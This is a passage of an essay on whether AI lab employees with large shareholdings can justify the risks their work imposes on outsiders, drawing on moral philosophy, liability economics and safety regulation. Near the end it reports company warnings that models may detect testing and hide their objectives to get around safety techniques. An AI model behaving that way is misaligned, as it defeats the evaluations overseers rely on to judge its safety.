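Some of the evidence that the risk is serious comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic, for example, warns of catastrophe in its own prospectus. An employee who thinks such warnings are exaggerated can reject the argument here, but she must then explain why her employer gives investors those warnings.

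Outsiders have not consented to the risk, but it is hard to say what their consent would involve. A lack of consent can't be enough to make a risk wrong, because if every exposed person had a veto, nobody could drive a car or build a dam. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder tries to work out which risks are acceptable given that people have rights, and remarks that earlier attempts had produced only philosophical sketches.

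People accept the risk of traffic partly because most of them travel by road themselves. Drivers also need licences, and compulsory insurance pays many of the people they injure. The risk from AI development is much less reciprocal. A retired nurse in Lagos does nothing that puts Anthropic's staff in comparable danger, and nobody requires AI companies to carry enough insurance to cover the disasters they warn about.

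The nurse may still benefit from AI even if she never uses it, for example if it helps researchers find a drug she later needs. That possibility matters, but benefits to outsiders as a group don't determine whether any one of them has grounds for complaint. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson calls it a myth that people should decide about risks by weighing the total risks against the total benefits. A factory might enrich a town of 50,000 while poisoning the residents of one street, and those residents could still justly complain even if the total benefits outweighed the total harm.

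To justify a risk, the benefits also have to depend on taking it. If a company could release the same drug-discovery tool after another month of testing, the prospect of a new drug is a poor reason to skip that month, even though it is a reason to build the tool. The current pace of AI development should usually be compared with more careful development, not with having no advanced AI at all, as defenders of AI labs tend to do. More careful development would preserve most of the benefits and delay some of them, though the delay would also harm people, such as patients who die before the drug arrives.

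The fact that the work is legal shows only that no government has forbidden it so far. Governments allowed lead in petrol for decades. A stronger argument from legality is that elected governments can consent to risks on their citizens' behalf, which is roughly how societies decide about airports and nuclear power stations. But the US government can consent only for Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. Other governments can restrict the AI products used in their countries, but they can't stop a training run in the United States.

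Outsiders have a good objection when a company exposes them to more risk than it needs to, or when they get little in return. Their objection is much weaker when the risk is small and the benefits to them are large. The size of the risk matters a great deal, and the next section discusses it.

### When someone else would do the job

The best-known discussion of replaceable workers is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished his doctorate, is in poor health and can't find work. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who has no such scruples and would probably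 push the research faster.

Utilitarians judge an act by how much wellbeing it produces overall, so they would tell George to accept. Williams disagreed, objecting to the idea that George is as responsible for what the other man does as for what he does himself. If that were true, other people's plans could oblige George to abandon the commitments he has built his life on. But Williams did not think people should always refuse to do harm themselves. In a companion case, where refusing to kill one person means that soldiers kill many, he thought the utilitarian was probably right.

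George's case mainly supports people who refuse a job. A researcher who thinks the race to build advanced AI is wrong can turn down a lab's offer, even if a less careful person will accept it. George needs the money far more than most AI researchers do, and Williams still thought it would be wrong for him to take the job. The case gives less guidance to someone who already works at a lab and believes in its aims, because nothing in the job violates that person's commitments.

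MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, defended taking a job in a harmful industry on the grounds that what matters is the difference between what you would do in the job and what your replacement would do. If a petrochemical engineer declines a post, another engineer takes it and the company emits about as much carbon dioxide as before. Carbon dioxide also harms everyone slightly, wherever it comes from, so nobody is worse off because this engineer took the job.

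MacAskill accepted that other jobs are less straightforward. A financial trader makes different trades than her replacement would have, so different people get hurt. AI researchers are more like the trader, because two researchers training the same model would probably leave different flaws in it. An agent built by the first might break into a hospital, while an agent built by the second might break into a bank. The bank's customers would then have been safe if the first researcher had kept the job, even if the total harm is the same.

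MacAskill still thought a job that harms others could be the better choice if the harm was an unintended side effect and the worker either caused less of it than her replacement would or achieved a much greater good. The greater good he had in mind was mostly charity, since he was writing about people who take well-paid jobs in order to give away much of their pay. He warned against confusing them with people who take the same jobs for selfish reasons. An employee who keeps her shares can't use the argument from charity, but she can still argue that she causes less harm than her replacement would, which MacAskill considered a reason to take a job even without any donations.

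The effect of refusing a job is hard to predict. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that the person hired instead also leaves a job behind, which someone else then fills. Suppose a researcher turns down OpenAI, which hires a researcher from Google instead, and Google then hires someone from a hedge fund. The AI industry has lost nothing, unless the researcher who refused was more useful than the recruit from the hedge fund. But if Google can't find anyone suitable, refusing the job at OpenAI has slightly slowed Google.

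80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation founded by Todd and MacAskill, did much to popularise the replaceability argument but later decided that it had exaggerated the argument's importance. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it explained that people who are a good fit for a job are probably not especially replaceable. It also recommended challenging anyone who claims to have little impact because somebody else would do the same work, since being confident of that takes a detailed analysis.

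An employee's pay is some evidence of how hard she is to replace. AI companies give researchers shares worth millions of dollars to stop them leaving, which would make little sense if equally good people were waiting to take over. A researcher who tells her manager that she is hard to replace can't easily tell the public that she is easy to replace. But wealth isn't always evidence of this, since an administrative assistant who joined Anthropic in 2024 may be both wealthy and easy to replace.

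### Taking part in what the company does

Even if the evaluator's company would release the same model on the same day without her, it may still be wrong for her to take part. *Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz, 2000) discusses the Allied crews who bombed Dresden in the Second World War and started a firestorm. Each airman could truthfully have said that the city would have burned without him. Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that most of us assume people are accountable only for harm that they made a difference to and could control, which would mean that nobody was accountable for Dresden.

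Kutz thinks that the most important harms of modern life are of this kind. His solution is the Complicity Principle, quoted in Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*: "I am accountable for what others do when I intentionally participate in the wrong". This holds whether or not the person's own part made a difference. If 100 engineers build a dangerous model together, each is accountable under this principle, even if the company could have managed without any one of them.

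Kutz also considers employees who try to separate their own work from their employer's. One is an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe some of them end up in land mines. Another, Miriam, has pacifist sympathies but researches technology that will probably go into weapons, in a university laboratory funded by the US Defense Department. She claims she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that deep down she must know it.

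Pauer-Studer thinks this relies too much on psychology, because some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension. She would ask instead whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent, given her employer's aims and rules. This seems the better test, because feeling untroubled doesn't excuse anyone from responsibility.

The test matters for people like the billing engineer at Anthropic, who has no conflict of interest over model safety. Handling only the payments is a weak defence, because the company's business is selling access to models and the engineer owns shares in the company. Complicity therefore applies to far more of the staff than conflicts of interest do. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, thinks that even Kutz's principle is too narrow.

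Nobody can be complicit unless the group is doing something wrong. The Dresden bomber crews set out to burn a city, whereas AI researchers set out to build something useful and hope that it harms nobody. Under Kutz's principle, employees can share responsibility for reckless development, but the recklessness has to be shown on other grounds. Kutz also insists that the right response to a participant depends on that participant's position. A chief executive who orders a release despite a failed test deserves much more blame than an accountant who learns about it afterwards.

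### When a careful insider makes the work safer

The older chemist also wanted George in the job because the other candidate's zeal alarmed him. Many people at AI labs could make the same argument about themselves, that if someone is going to decide how to test a model for dangerous behaviour, it should be someone who worries about it.

MacAskill gives Oskar Schindler as an extreme example of a good insider. Schindler ran factories that supplied the Nazi army, but he used the money to save 1,200 Jews and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than somebody else would have. His defence depends on what he did differently from the person who would have replaced him, and the same is true of an AI researcher. An evaluator who finds a flaw that others would have missed makes the product safer. A researcher's worries about AI don't make it safer if she still works as fast as her unworried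 colleagues, and if she is unusually good at making models more powerful, she increases the danger.

Few insiders could deliberately hold back production, as Oskar Schindler did, without deceiving their employer and colleagues. But they can refuse to approve an inadequate test, insist on putting a warning in writing, or spend their time on safety work that a less worried person would neglect. An employee who does none of these things deserves little credit for her private concerns.

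MacAskill worried that people who take lucrative jobs for good reasons would gradually adopt their colleagues' values. He suggested announcing one's intentions publicly, so that it would be embarrassing to abandon them. An evaluator at an AI lab could similarly write down, before the tests begin, which results would make her oppose a release, and give a copy to somebody she can't easily fool. Her confidence that she would notice herself changing is weak evidence that she would, given how badly the agents in the valuation experiment judged their own impartiality.

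Even a careful insider may do some harm by joining, because a respected safety researcher makes a company look more trustworthy, which helps it recruit staff and raise money. To know whether she improves things overall, she would have to weigh this effect against the good her work does. The effect was probably largest in the companies' early years, when they were small and a few well-known names could persuade others to join.

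Companies also use the insider argument, saying that if they don't build advanced AI, a more reckless competitor will. This can be true of one company, but they can't all be more careful than the others. If each believes that it is, each has a reason to hire more people and move faster, which puts outsiders at greater risk than if none had accepted the argument.

### How much the employee's gain counts

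If we judge actions by adding up their benefits and harms, an employee's profit is a benefit like any other and isn't wrong in itself. But then the staff could justify a dangerous release by getting rich enough from it, which would be strange.

Suppose a release would add $1 million to the wealth of each of 5,000 employees who already have $40 million each, for a total gain of $5 billion. It would also make possible a new kind of fraud that would cost 50,000 outsiders their life savings of $80,000 each, for a total loss of $4 billion. The gains exceed the losses by $1 billion. But losing everything hurts a person far more than another million helps someone who already has $40 million, so anyone who adds up wellbeing instead of dollars would reject the release.

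Now suppose 500 million customers would also get a convenience worth $20 each, which adds $10 billion in benefits. On a summing view, this could well justify the release, even after allowing for how badly the fraud victims suffer. The employees' wealth hardly matters. If an AI product is worth its risks on this view, the reason will nearly always be its benefits to customers and the public.

Under other moral views, which philosophers call contractualist, the answer depends on whether each exposed person could reasonably accept what is happening to them. Someone who has lost $80,000 in savings can object very strongly to the release. A customer who had to do without the product could complain only about losing $20 worth of convenience, and having 500 million such customers doesn't make the complaint stronger, because none of them would lose more than $20. An employee could complain about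 missing out on $1 million, but that complaint is much weaker than the one about lost savings, because the employee would still be rich.

A strict version of this view would forbid too much. It would rule out ambulance services, because an ambulance will eventually injure a pedestrian, who will have a stronger complaint than most passengers would have had about a slightly slower journey. A more workable version lets people impose risks on one another if the arrangement is fair to everyone exposed, gives each of them a worthwhile benefit and avoids unnecessary danger. Employees can make money under such an arrangement, as ambulance drivers do, but they can't cite that money as a reason for outsiders to accept the risk.

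Both kinds of view suggest that the profit is rarely what makes the work wrong. If it would be acceptable for unpaid volunteers to build a certain model, it is hard to see why paying them should make it unacceptable, and work that would be reckless for volunteers is also reckless for paid staff. The exception is when the money changes what people do, for example when a company takes an extra risk that its staff would have refused if they owned no shares. The profit then increases the danger, and the problem is again a conflict of interest.

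The argument against the evaluator also moves from the premise that she gains from the work to the conclusion that she does it for private gain. But many people gain from work they do mainly for other reasons. She could ask herself whether she would do the same job for an ordinary salary, though she may not be able to answer accurately.

### Why high pay weakens an excuse

Money matters more in deciding how much to blame someone for work that is wrong. An excuse gives a reason to blame a person less for a wrong act, whereas a justification shows that the act was right.

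Suppose two testers both approve a model although they believe the tests were too short. One has $5,000 in savings and would lose his visa if the company dismissed him. The other has $30 million in shares that she could sell tomorrow. Both decisions expose outsiders to the same danger, so if one approval is wrong, so is the other. But most people would blame the first tester less, because he could have lost his home and his right to stay in the country by refusing, a risk the second tester did not face.

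If the tests had been thorough, both testers would have been equally right to approve the model, even if the second had made another $1 million that day.

A large stake doesn't make an excuse much stronger, because hardship depends mostly on what people are left with. Someone might object that giving up $10 million is a bigger sacrifice than giving up $10,000, and that morality shouldn't demand heroism. But a researcher who gives up $10 million and still has a house, savings and other job offers hasn't become poor. If she gives in instead, the size of the temptation explains her choice but doesn't excuse it much, just as an embezzler isn't less guilty because there was more money in the safe.

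Whether employees can cite need as an excuse depends on how much money they can use. Before a tender offer or a listing, an employee might own $5 million of shares on paper and still struggle to pay rent in San Francisco, so need could still be a real excuse. Most of Anthropic's long-serving staff have had a harder time using that excuse since the company's listing.

Wealth also makes ignorance a weaker excuse. A cleaner at an AI company may have no idea whether its models are dangerous, but a well-paid researcher has the training to understand the evidence and can afford to take a month off to study it or to hire a lawyer before speaking out. If she avoids finding out because the answer might cost her money, her ignorance is partly her own choice.

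### Whether compensation would answer the objection

Outsiders might accept a risk if someone compensated them for it. In the fraud example, the employees and customers gain $15 billion, so they could repay the victims' $4 billion and still be better off. But the victims have the same complaint until someone actually pays them. Money can't compensate the dead, and a company that caused a large enough disaster would be unable to pay.

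Giving outsiders a share of the profits in advance would be one way to make them beneficiaries. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI while people and governments all over the world buy shares in them. The host country's government would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom thinks this is close to how AI development already works. In a preamble to the version on the forum LessWrong, he says he is proposing it so that people can compare it with other options, not out of "a very high level of conviction". A later work, *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), compares it with other models and collects criticisms of it.

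Bostrom's proposal is mainly meant to spread ownership and reduce rivalry between countries, so judging it only as a way to compensate people for risk would be unfair. But it is directly relevant to the complaint that insiders profit from a risk outsiders bear, because it would let someone in Kenya or Peru buy a share of the profit and perhaps a vote.

But most people exposed to the risk can't afford to invest. Someone with $100 to spare could have bought one Anthropic share at the offering price of $83, and would gain $747 if the price rose tenfold. The average employee's holding, worth about $44 million at the offering price, would gain about $396 million. An investor in Kenya might face the same danger as the employee but would gain far less.

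Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, but he compares his proposal with an alternative, a project that belongs equally to all Americans and to nobody else. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everybody owns the same amount to nearly 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and about 0.96 for the American project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population.

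This is a fair point against nationalising AI to make it more democratic, but it doesn't help somebody who owns no shares under either plan. A coefficient of 0.9 is still extreme inequality, and an arrangement that is less unfair than the alternatives can still be unfair to the people it endangers.

Bostrom also suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who are too poor to invest. That would reach more of the people exposed to the risk, but a poor country's government would have to spend money on AI shares that it could have spent on clinics. Buying a share at a fair price doesn't compensate the buyer, who has only exchanged money for something of equal value. Anthropic's employees, by contrast, received their equity as part of their pay. To compensate outsiders in the same way, the companies would have to give them shares for free.

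Even free shares would compensate outsiders for only some harms. If AI companies prospered by replacing human workers, the shares would pay well and could help a translator who lost her job to a successful model. They would pay little if the accident that caused the harm also ruined the company, and nothing in a disaster large enough to close the stock market.

If AI creates astronomical wealth, people may not need shares at all. Bostrom imagines one slightly generous person who ends up with 1,000 galaxies and gives away 0.1%, which he reckons would be enough to give everyone alive ten solar systems. He also gives several reasons why this might never happen. Even if it did, outsiders would be relying on a gift they had no right to demand. Taxes on AI profits would give people a firmer claim and wouldn't require them to invest first, but the United States would collect much of the money and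 have no obligation to share it with the rest of the world.

Buying shares is also a poor substitute for consent. A shareholder with one vote among billions can't refuse a risk, and people without shares have no vote. Wide ownership could also make it harder to stop a dangerous project. Bostrom counts it as an advantage that powerful people would have a personal reason to protect the companies' property rights, but this would give them much the same conflict of interest as the companies' employees. He suggests that one country might own as much as 20% of an AGI company, and a government with that stake could lose billions of dollars by halting an unsafe model.

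## How the size of the risk changes the analysis

A larger danger usually makes a conflict of interest more serious, but beyond some point it no longer increases what shareholders stand to lose. An Anthropic employee with $40 million in shares has good reason to fear an accident that costs the company $10 billion in damages. The same employee has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs outsiders $5 trillion or $20 trillion, because either would make the shares worthless.

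### Measuring how severe a conflict is

The National Academies committee treated conflicts of interest as varying in severity. A conflict is more severe if the secondary interest is more likely to influence decisions unduly, and if the resulting harm could be more serious. The likelihood depends on how valuable the interest is, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has. The seriousness of the harm depends on how important the primary interest is, how far the consequences spread, and whether the person has to answer to anyone.

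A risk evaluator with a $300,000 salary and $40 million in shares has a severe conflict by most of these criteria. The committee suggested comparing the interest with a typical income in the profession, and these shares are worth about 133 years of the evaluator's salary. It gave a consulting agreement lasting several years and a seat on a company's board as examples of a close relationship, and a full-time job is closer than either. It thought independent review would make a conflict less severe, but only if the reviewers had no conflicts themselves. At an AI company, the colleagues who check an evaluator's work usually own shares too.

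The committee offered no formula for combining the answers. It assessed the likelihood of bias separately from the size of the harm, which is reasonable in medicine. At an AI company the two are connected, because the size of the harm determines how much of it shareholders would have to pay for.

### When the company can pay for the harm

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could earn an extra $300 million by releasing a model a month early, but skipping the last month of tests would add a 5% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage. If courts make the company pay in full, the expected cost is $500 million, so an early release would leave the company $200 million worse off on average. An employee with $40 million in shares owns 0.004% of the company and would expect to lose $8,000. That loss is small, but it gives the employee the same reason to wait that the public has, which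 an employee with only a salary would lack.

Liability has this effect only if victims recover most of what they lose. If they recovered 40%, the company would expect to pay $200 million, and an early release would make shareholders $100 million better off even though society as a whole still lost $200 million. In this example, shareholders gain from the early release if the company expects to pay less than 60% of the damage. Victims of an AI accident might easily recover less than that, since they may be unable to prove which model hurt them, or may each have lost too little to justify suing.

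AI companies face some legal pressure. NPR reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could bring a public backlash and regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business. Anthropic's shareholders therefore have a reason to want OpenAI to be careful. But an incident lowers the share price only if investors hear about it, so employees also have a reason to keep a near miss quiet.

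### When the harm is larger than the company

A company's market value overstates what it could pay victims. Anthropic was worth around $1 trillion in late November 2026, but it couldn't raise nearly that much by selling new shares after a disaster, because the share price would already have collapsed. It had also committed to paying roughly $500 billion for chips and data centres, in some cases over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. The suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever money was left.

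Insurance probably wouldn't cover all the damage from a catastrophic AI accident. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors even the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover one. An insurer that expected to pay for such an accident would charge a careless company more, so a company without full coverage loses that incentive to be careful.

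If the company runs out of assets, the law generally limits its shareholders' losses to the value of their shares, although people can still be liable for their own wrongdoing. Victims normally can't claim a house that an employee bought with money from an earlier share sale.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to release a powerful model. There is a 90% chance that the release doubles the company's value, and a 10% chance that it causes an accident that destroys the company and does $20 trillion of damage to outsiders. An employee with $40 million in shares has a 90% chance of gaining $40 million and a 10% chance of losing $40 million, which is an expected gain of $32 million. Society, including the shareholders, has a 90% chance of gaining $1 trillion and a 10% chance of losing $21 trillion. That is an expected loss of $1.2 trillion. (If the company's $1 trillion went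 to the victims instead of disappearing, the expected loss would be $1.1 trillion.)

More generally, let *p* be the chance of disaster, *G* the company's gain if all goes well, *V* its current value and *D* the damage to outsiders. Shareholders gain on average if (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *V*. Society gains only if (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × (*V* + *D*). With the numbers above, shareholders should favour the release if the chance of disaster is below 50%, but society should favour it only if the chance is below about 4.5%.

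| Chance of disaster | Expected result for a $40 million holder | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | gain of $38.4 million | gain of $0.56 trillion |
| 10% | gain of $32 million | loss of $1.2 trillion |
| 30% | gain of $16 million | loss of $5.6 trillion |
| 50% | nothing | loss of $10 trillion |

These invented numbers leave out the benefits to customers. If a successful release also brought customers $2 trillion of benefits, society would gain $0.6 trillion on average at a 10% risk, and the release might be a good idea. But the employee would have the same $32 million incentive to favour it with or without those benefits.

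Expected value also leaves out how much people dislike losing everything. An employee with nearly all their savings in the company might refuse a 10% chance of ruin even for good odds of doubling their money. This may make the employee more careful than a fund that owns shares in hundreds of companies. But the employee would be protecting $40 million, and would be no more careful if the possible damage to outsiders were $40 trillion instead of $20 trillion.

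### When everybody could die

Extinction might seem different from smaller risks, because shareholders would die too and couldn't use their gains. On this argument, anyone who seriously believed that AI could kill everyone would put safety first, however many shares they owned. It would follow that employees who keep building AI think the danger is small or that their work reduces it.

Katja Grace answered this argument in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). People can badly want humanity to survive and still gamble with its survival, because they get the benefit of the gamble while nearly all of the harm falls on others. In one of her examples, someone must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet built. They believe some model will eventually threaten humanity, but think there is only a 1% chance that it is this one. Calling off the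 project would badly damage their career, and they don't value humanity's future ten times as much as that career, so they deploy the model.

The figure of ten seems to be based on the assumption that a person who calls off the project loses about a tenth of their career's value, since a 1% risk of losing something worth ten careers is an expected loss of a tenth of a career. A person who would lose their whole career would call off the project only if they valued humanity's future at least 100 times as much as their career.

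Grace adds that in many scenarios decades would pass between the decision and the disaster, so the people who made the decision would have plenty of time to enjoy the money. People who expect somebody else to deploy the same system anyway, as in the argument about replaceable workers, will also think that holding back makes them very little safer.

A rough calculation can compare one person's interest in survival with everyone's. US officials use the value of a statistical life to decide whether safety measures are worth their cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated for changes in prices and incomes) currently sets it at $14.2 million. At that value, 100,000 people who would each pay $142 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of dying would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected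 death.

Suppose a purely selfish employee used the same rate to decide what risks to take for money. For $400,000, the employee would accept up to about a 2.8% risk of death. If the risk is of human extinction, it amounts to about 230 million expected deaths among the world's 8.3 billion people, but the employee has considered only the risk to their own life.

This arithmetic assumes that the payment people want rises in proportion to the risk, which is roughly true for small risks but false for large ones. At the same rate, the employee would accept certain death for $14.2 million, and $40 million would correspond to a meaningless 282% chance of dying. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, used a figure of this kind, about £1 million, in 2001. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* explains that the figure is neither the value society would put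 on a real person's life nor fair compensation for losing it. The arithmetic also assumes that the employee is purely selfish, which hardly anyone is. But if a more cautious employee accepted only a tenth of the risk, 0.28%, that would still mean about 23 million expected deaths.

The risk to insiders' own lives probably protects the public from the most reckless decisions, since few people would accept a 50% chance of dying next year for any amount of money. It protects the public much less against a risk of 1% or 0.1%, which a person might rationally accept for themselves.

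### Trading economic growth against extinction

A useful baseline is how much risk would be acceptable if nobody had a conflict of interest. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) imagined a planner who counts everybody equally and must decide how long to use a technology that makes people richer but might kill them all.

In his simplest model, each year of advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by *g* and carries a probability *δ* of extinction. The planner should continue as long as *g* is at least *δ* × *v*, where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the average American, *v* is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year, the 10% gain exceeds the 6% loss, so the planner should continue. If the yearly risk is 2%,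 the loss is 12% and the planner should stop at once.

As the planner keeps running the AI, people get richer and have more to lose, so *v* rises until the risk is no longer worth taking. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra money loses its value to them, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same to them, and with a 1% yearly risk the planner would run the AI for 40 years. People would become 55 times richer, with a one in three chance of extinction. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, quotes Jones calling this result surprising. If γ is 2, the planner would stop after 4.5 years, when consumption had grown by 57% and the total risk had reached 4%. Jones made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2%, so these results only illustrate the tradeoff.

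A second model replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble at the start. The table gives the largest chance of extinction the planner would accept to raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, or to get unlimited consumption immediately. In the middle column, AI also halves the death rate, so people live for 200 years on average instead of 100.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption |
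|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because rich people gain little from more money. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because extra years don't lose their value in the same way and the planner is then weighing years of life gained against years of life lost.

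Jones warns against treating these results as an answer to whether society should stop AI. His planner regards a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, whereas many people think extinction is worse, partly because it would prevent all future generations. In his model's unlimited-consumption case, giving the future more weight pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but to more than 90% if it halves the death rate. The models also leave out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, although AI companies usually face that choice before a release.

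The planner also assumes everyone gets an equal share of the gains. Jones's formula can instead be applied to one selfish person. With γ at 2, a person's wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is their consumption as a multiple of the US average and death counts as zero. A new employee with average consumption who expects to consume ten times as much would see their wellbeing rise from 6 to 6.9, so they would accept up to a 13% risk of extinction. A colleague who already consumes ten times the average and expects to double it would go from 6.9 to 6.95, and would accept only a 0.7% risk. An outsider who expects to gain nothing should accept no risk.

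If this is roughly right, Anthropic's listing gave its long-serving staff less reason to risk extinction, because they now have comfortable lives to lose. It gave them more reason to risk disasters they would survive, because they would still have the money from shares they have already sold if the company failed. Even the rich colleague's 0.7% risk of extinction equals about 60 million expected deaths.

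### How much one employee can change

Few employees decide alone whether to risk a catastrophe. Suppose an evaluator's objection has a 1% chance of delaying a release by a month. The delay would reduce the chance of extinction by one in 10,000 and the company's value by 0.1%. An evaluator with $40 million in shares then loses an average of $400 by objecting. The objection reduces the evaluator's own risk of death by one in a million, which is worth about $14 at the value the US government places on preventing a death. It saves an average of 8,300 lives worldwide.

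A purely selfish evaluator would keep quiet to save $386. But the evaluator would only have to value each stranger's life at about five cents to object. Having little influence doesn't alter this, because halving the chance that the objection succeeds also halves the money lost and the lives saved. (A manager's irritation is different, since the evaluator may suffer it even if the objection fails.)

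The same calculation raises a doubt about Grace's example. If her decision-maker's career is worth $10 million, valuing humanity's future at less than ten careers means valuing each living person at less than 1.2 cents. Very few people would say they care so little. She could reply that people's concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of lives. AI Impacts points out that people rarely give much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit from it more.

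So an evaluator who stays silent is more likely to doubt that the delay would reduce the risk at all than to be callous. Anyone who decides that the last month of tests is useless sees a $400 loss and no benefit. The experiments on biased judgment suggest that people reach this sort of conclusion too easily when it suits them. If 200 people at a company share the same bias, their small mistakes will all be in the same direction.

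### What safety regulators accept

Governments already limit the risks that dangerous industries may impose on the public. The British Health and Safety Executive's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites such as chemical plants, sorts risks to individuals into three bands. For a broadly acceptable risk, following good practice may be enough. A tolerable risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Operators must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of the cost. In Britain, the usual upper limit for a tolerable risk to a member of the public is a one in 10,000 chance of death per year.

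Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans in the next decade, according to Hindustan Times. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year, or 100 times the British limit. The comparison is rough, because the limit applies to people near a single site, whereas Hubinger was estimating the danger from all AI. Engineers can also base many of their estimates on past failures, while human extinction has no precedent. But even if his estimate is 100 times too high, the risk would only just fall within the tolerable band, and a plant operator would still have to make it as low as reasonably practicable.

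To prove that it has done so, an operator must explain what more it could do and why it hasn't done it. It can refuse a reasonable safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE mentions a suggestion that an operator facing the highest tolerable risks should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit. A prevented death was valued at £1.65 million in 2008, so the operator would spend up to £16.5 million to prevent one.

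In the evaluator's example, a month's delay costs a $1 trillion company $1 billion and prevents 830,000 expected deaths, or about $1,200 per death prevented. If those numbers were right, the company could not justify refusing the delay under this test. The company would presumably dispute the one-in-10,000 estimate, and would be right to ask where it came from.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* tells officials to demand stricter precautions as uncertainty increases, particularly if the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations. It also tells them to consider a ban if the benefits can't justify the risk. After four young people died canoeing at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began to license adventure activities, even though such deaths had been rare.

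The same document supports some of the AI companies' arguments. A long and thorough search that finds no evidence of a danger may suggest that the danger is small. Reducing one risk can also increase another, as when a ban on one solvent leads factories to use a more hazardous one. An AI company could argue that delaying its model would help a more careless rival, but under HSE's approach it would have to examine that tradeoff instead of asserting it.

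### What insiders and their critics say about the danger

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Nolan gives no time limit for this estimate, so it doesn't confirm Hubinger's, which covers only the next decade. A person could believe in a 25% chance of eventual catastrophe and still think the next ten years will probably be safe.

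Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that people within the company share its concern about catastrophe. Companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, since shareholders can sue over risks they were not told about. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. But Anthropic's ran to 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX, and Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) says that few companies, if any, have ever warned investors about human extinction. The prospectus is good evidence that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously, though not of how likely it is.

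Anthropic's more technical warnings may be more useful. The company says that models may detect when someone is testing them, which creates "a significant limitation" on its ability to judge their safety. Its models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and they do a growing share of the company's safety research, according to Nolan. These problems make a reassuring test result less convincing, regardless of who owns shares in the company.

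Many people reject the warnings. Donald Trump called the AI leaders' concerns "a hoax", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called them a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. Huang added that if the labs can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". The Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik has argued that fears of an apocalypse distract people from the harm AI already does. Other critics described in Hindustan Times think that AI's benefits, such as new drugs, outweigh its risks, or that earlier warnings about job losses were marketing stunts.

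Trump and Huang have interests too. The Trump administration wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, and Huang's company, Nvidia, would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. The sceptics have a stronger argument when they question how anyone arrived at a number. No one has observed how often advanced AI destroys a civilisation, so an estimate of 10% reflects how worried somebody is, and equally informed people give very different estimates. For the same reason, a confident estimate of 0.01% is as doubtful as a confident estimate of 10%.

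### When the people with a stake supply the estimates

We can't measure how severe a conflict of interest is without estimating the possible harm, and for AI, much of that estimate comes from people who have the conflict. If owning shares in a lab has led an evaluator to underestimate a danger, they will also underestimate how serious their own conflict is, and may conclude that nobody needs to check their work.

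Insiders mostly publish alarming estimates of the risk, even though their shares would seem to encourage reassuring ones. Perhaps they are just being honest. But a warning about AI in general also suggests that the company's product is powerful, so owning shares could lead insiders to raise their estimates of the general risk and lower their estimates for the company's next model. The company uses the estimate for its next model to decide whether to release it, and outsiders rarely see how the company reached that estimate.

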